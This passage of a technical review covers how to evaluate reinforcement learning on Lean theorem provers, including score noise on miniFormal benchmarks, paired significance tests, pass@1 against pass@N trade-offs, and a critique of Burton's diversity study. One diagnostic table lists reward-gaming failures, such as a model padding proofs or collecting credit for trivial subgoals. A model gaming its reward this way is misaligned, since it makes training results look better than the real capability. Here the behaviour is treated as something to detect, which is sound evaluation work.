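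Step counts can mislead when comparing proof lengths. *Reap* (2026) found that later reinforcement learning shortened a Lean prover's proofs partly by packing several operations into one step, so the comparison should include token counts as well. A comparison of distinct proofs should use the same number of accepted proofs from each model, since 20 accepted proofs will usually contain more variety than five.

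Testing the fix from a second starting checkpoint is also worth the compute, because the gain can differ between checkpoints. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, ordinary reinforcement learning added 2.4 points at pass@32 to one prover and nothing to another, which had already been through distillation and reinforcement learning.

Different failures leave different traces in these measurements.

| Failure | Pattern |
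|---|---|
| The model concentrates on its likeliest proofs | Pass@1 rises, pass@512 falls, and there are fewer distinct proofs |
| The model improves only on easy problems | Pass@1 rises, pass@512 stays flat, and the hard group doesn't improve |
| The model forgets easy problems | The hard group improves while the easy group gets worse |
| The model pads its proofs | Raw length rises, but length after simplification doesn't |
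| The model collects credit for trivial subgoals | It proves more subgoals per attempt but no more theorems |
| The gain came from extra compute | The gain disappears at equal GPU-hours |
| The gain came from a lucky run | The gain shrinks or changes sign with other training seeds |

### How much a miniF2F score varies by chance

If a prover solves a share p of n problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is about

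$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{244}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points when it solves 49% of miniF2F's 244 problems. The score would typically move by about that much if the benchmark contained 244 other problems of the same kind.

Published error bars are often much smaller. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) give their fine-tuned model a pass@32 of 48.2% ± 0.6%. The 0.6 is the standard deviation when the same model attempts the same problems again, so it includes luck in sampling but not luck in the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and shows that their variances sum to the total variance. The formula above gives a total standard deviation of 3.2 points for one test run, so data noise alone is √(3.2² − 0.6²), or about 3.1 points. Repeating the test on the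 same problems would hardly reduce the uncertainty about how the prover would do on new ones.

Treating two such scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 4.5 points. A gain would then have to reach about nine points, or 22 problems, to pass the usual 5% significance test. That is too pessimistic when both models took the same test. Similar models tend to solve the same problems, and a problem that both solve or both fail can't show which is better. If only the new model solves b problems and only the old one solves c, the standard error of the difference is

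$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In each row below, the new model solves 124 problems and the old one 116, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The last column shows how often two equally good models would split the changed problems at least this unevenly.

| Solved only by new model | Solved only by old model | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | Probability by chance |
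|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 4% |
| 14 | 6 | 4.5 points | 1.8 points | 12% |
| 24 | 16 | 4.5 points | 2.6 points | 27% |

The same gain is fairly good evidence that the fix worked in the first row, but poor evidence in the third. If a paper publishes only the two totals, readers can't tell which row applies.

Wang works through a similar case for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points, and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging would help less with pass@32 on miniF2F, where sampling luck is already small, so adding test problems would help more.

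A paired test with one training run per recipe shows only that the two models differ. Wang found that two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can also differ significantly. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points from the seeds alone. With three runs of each recipe, that standard error falls to 1.2 points.

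The strongest provers solve almost all of miniF2F, so it leaves little room to measure further improvement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, lists a Seed-Prover result of 243 problems out of 244. It also notes that the scores it compares come from different set-ups, so small gaps between them mean little. Smaller models still have room to improve on miniF2F, but He and colleagues found its results too inconsistent at their scale and relied mainly on their held-out theorems.

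### Whether training adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of pass@1 rising while pass@N falls, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

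The original model could solve nearly all of the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@N curve.

A model can guess a final answer given enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's, but this only slightly narrowed the gap. Their evidence that the original model would write the same solutions as the trained model is weaker, because the probability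 analysis behind it used only two problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted gains and losses problem by problem. Out of 3,404 problems, one heavily trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, gained 48 and lost 175. It did solve some problems that its starting model had failed in over a thousand attempts. Another comparison used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same dataset, one by fine-tuning on solutions and the other with DAPO, the GRPO variant. These are their results on Minerva's 272 questions.

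| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% | 28 | 18 |
| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% | 12 | 34 |

Someone who looked only at pass@1 would choose DAPO, although fine-tuning left the model able to solve 32 more questions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 fell. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure much, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it worse at other problems. Their GRPO run shows the crossover on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

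| Model | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Much of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Testing several checkpoints at large N would have shown when to stop.

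Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. These updates could only make sampled wrong answers less likely, and ordinary GRPO would have skipped these problems. Their full method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, roughly matched the original model at pass@256 on three of four test sets. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

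Other replies disagree about whether the narrowing is permanent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, then may widen it if training continues long enough. The checkpoints in the previous two studies mostly show the reverse, with new successes appearing early and losses building up later, though a much longer run might behave differently. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's help on problems near its limit before reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model can supply new solutions.

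*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether training on verifier rewards amplifies existing skills or can combine them into new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first view, with evidence that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises the chance of finding a proof from one in 100,000 to one in ten per attempt, the ability is new to anyone who makes 256 attempts, although the original model could in principle have found the proof. A useful test for a prover is whether training helps it solve more theorems in a practical number of attempts.

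In Lean, a prover trained with reinforcement learning (RL) can fall behind the fine-tuned model it started from when both get many attempts per problem, but it doesn't always. Xin, Ren and colleagues found that RL helped DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on miniF2F at every number of attempts they tested. With 102,400 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 60.2% and the fine-tuned model 57.4%, a difference of seven problems. On ProofNet as a whole, the RL model's lead had disappeared by 25,600 attempts, when it scored 22.6% and the fine-tuned model 22.9%. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested the same two models on its own benchmark and found the RL model ahead at 3,200 attempts, by 50.4% to 46.8%. But when He and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with GRPO on different data, the GRPO model fell behind the fine-tuned one within several hundred attempts.

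### Burton's plateau at 42 problems

In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton tested whether more attempts help DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on miniF2F. The baseline used an empty prompt, a temperature of 0.6, at most 1,024 tokens per proof and a 120-second limit for Lean. The alternative gave each of the first 15 attempts a different opening. One was empty and the others were tactics such as `simp`, `intros` and `norm_num`. Later attempts reused these openings with a short hint added.

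| Attempts per problem | Solved with ordinary sampling | Solved with fixed openings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

With 16 attempts per problem, the fixed openings solved 20 problems that the baseline missed and missed three that it solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. But these counts, and the headline improvement of 45%, come from the best of three sampling seeds. The net gains across the three seeds were 17, 9 and 11 problems, an average improvement of about a third. The model solved 38 problems with a reworded instruction, the same number as the baseline, and 48 with hints that didn't prescribe tactics.

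The plateau comes from a single seed, and even in DeepSeek's own tests the step from 32 to 64 attempts added only 0.7 points. Burton's count of opening tactics is better evidence that the model lacked variety. Over as many as 64 attempts, the median theorem got only two different first tactics, and nearly half the theorems got only one. (Sampling stopped at the first success, so the count understates variety on the solved theorems.)

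The larger puzzle is that Burton's baseline solved 17.2% of the problems with 32 attempts, while Xin and colleagues reported 50.0% for the same model. Burton does not explain the gap, but the set-ups differ. Xin and colleagues used a temperature of 1, a limit of 2,048 tokens, a 300-second time limit for Lean and the guiding prompts they had trained the model on.

The token limit is an unlikely cause, since a stricter limit used by He and colleagues hardly affected a closely related model. Temperature is also unlikely to be the main cause. A lower temperature usually makes a single attempt more reliable, yet the first attempt with an empty opening solved only 16 problems. The shorter time limit could prevent some proofs, but probably not two thirds of them.

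The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the prompt and the code that cleaned up the model's output before Lean checked it. The model was sensitive to its prompt, since adding a meaningless comment cut the number of solved problems from 38 to 25. Goedel-Prover also scored lower in this set-up, at 36.9% with 32 attempts compared with about 57.5% in its own team's tests, which suggests a problem with the evaluation rather than with one model. A rerun with DeepSeek's guiding prompts would show how much of the gap the prompts explain.

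The fixed openings may therefore have made up for a poor prompt as well as a lack of variety. Theorems that at least three of four test runs with other provers had solved account for 15 of the net gain of 17 problems. The best result, 60 problems, is less than half of the 122 that Xin and colleagues' score corresponds to.

Burton attributes the lack of variety to reinforcement learning, partly because the base model solved nothing in the same tests. But DeepSeek also fine-tuned the base model on millions of examples before applying reinforcement learning. In Xin and colleagues' tests with 128 attempts, the base model solved 29.7% of problems when its prompt included three example proofs, the fine-tuned version solved 50.4%, and the final version solved 51.6%. Most of the ability, and perhaps much of the narrowing, could have come from fine-tuning. Goedel-Prover, which had no reinforcement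 learning, also failed to improve when its attempts doubled from 16 to 32, staying at 36.9%, although fixed openings made it solve ten fewer problems on average instead of more. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require running the same tests on DeepSeek's fine-tuned version, which is publicly available.
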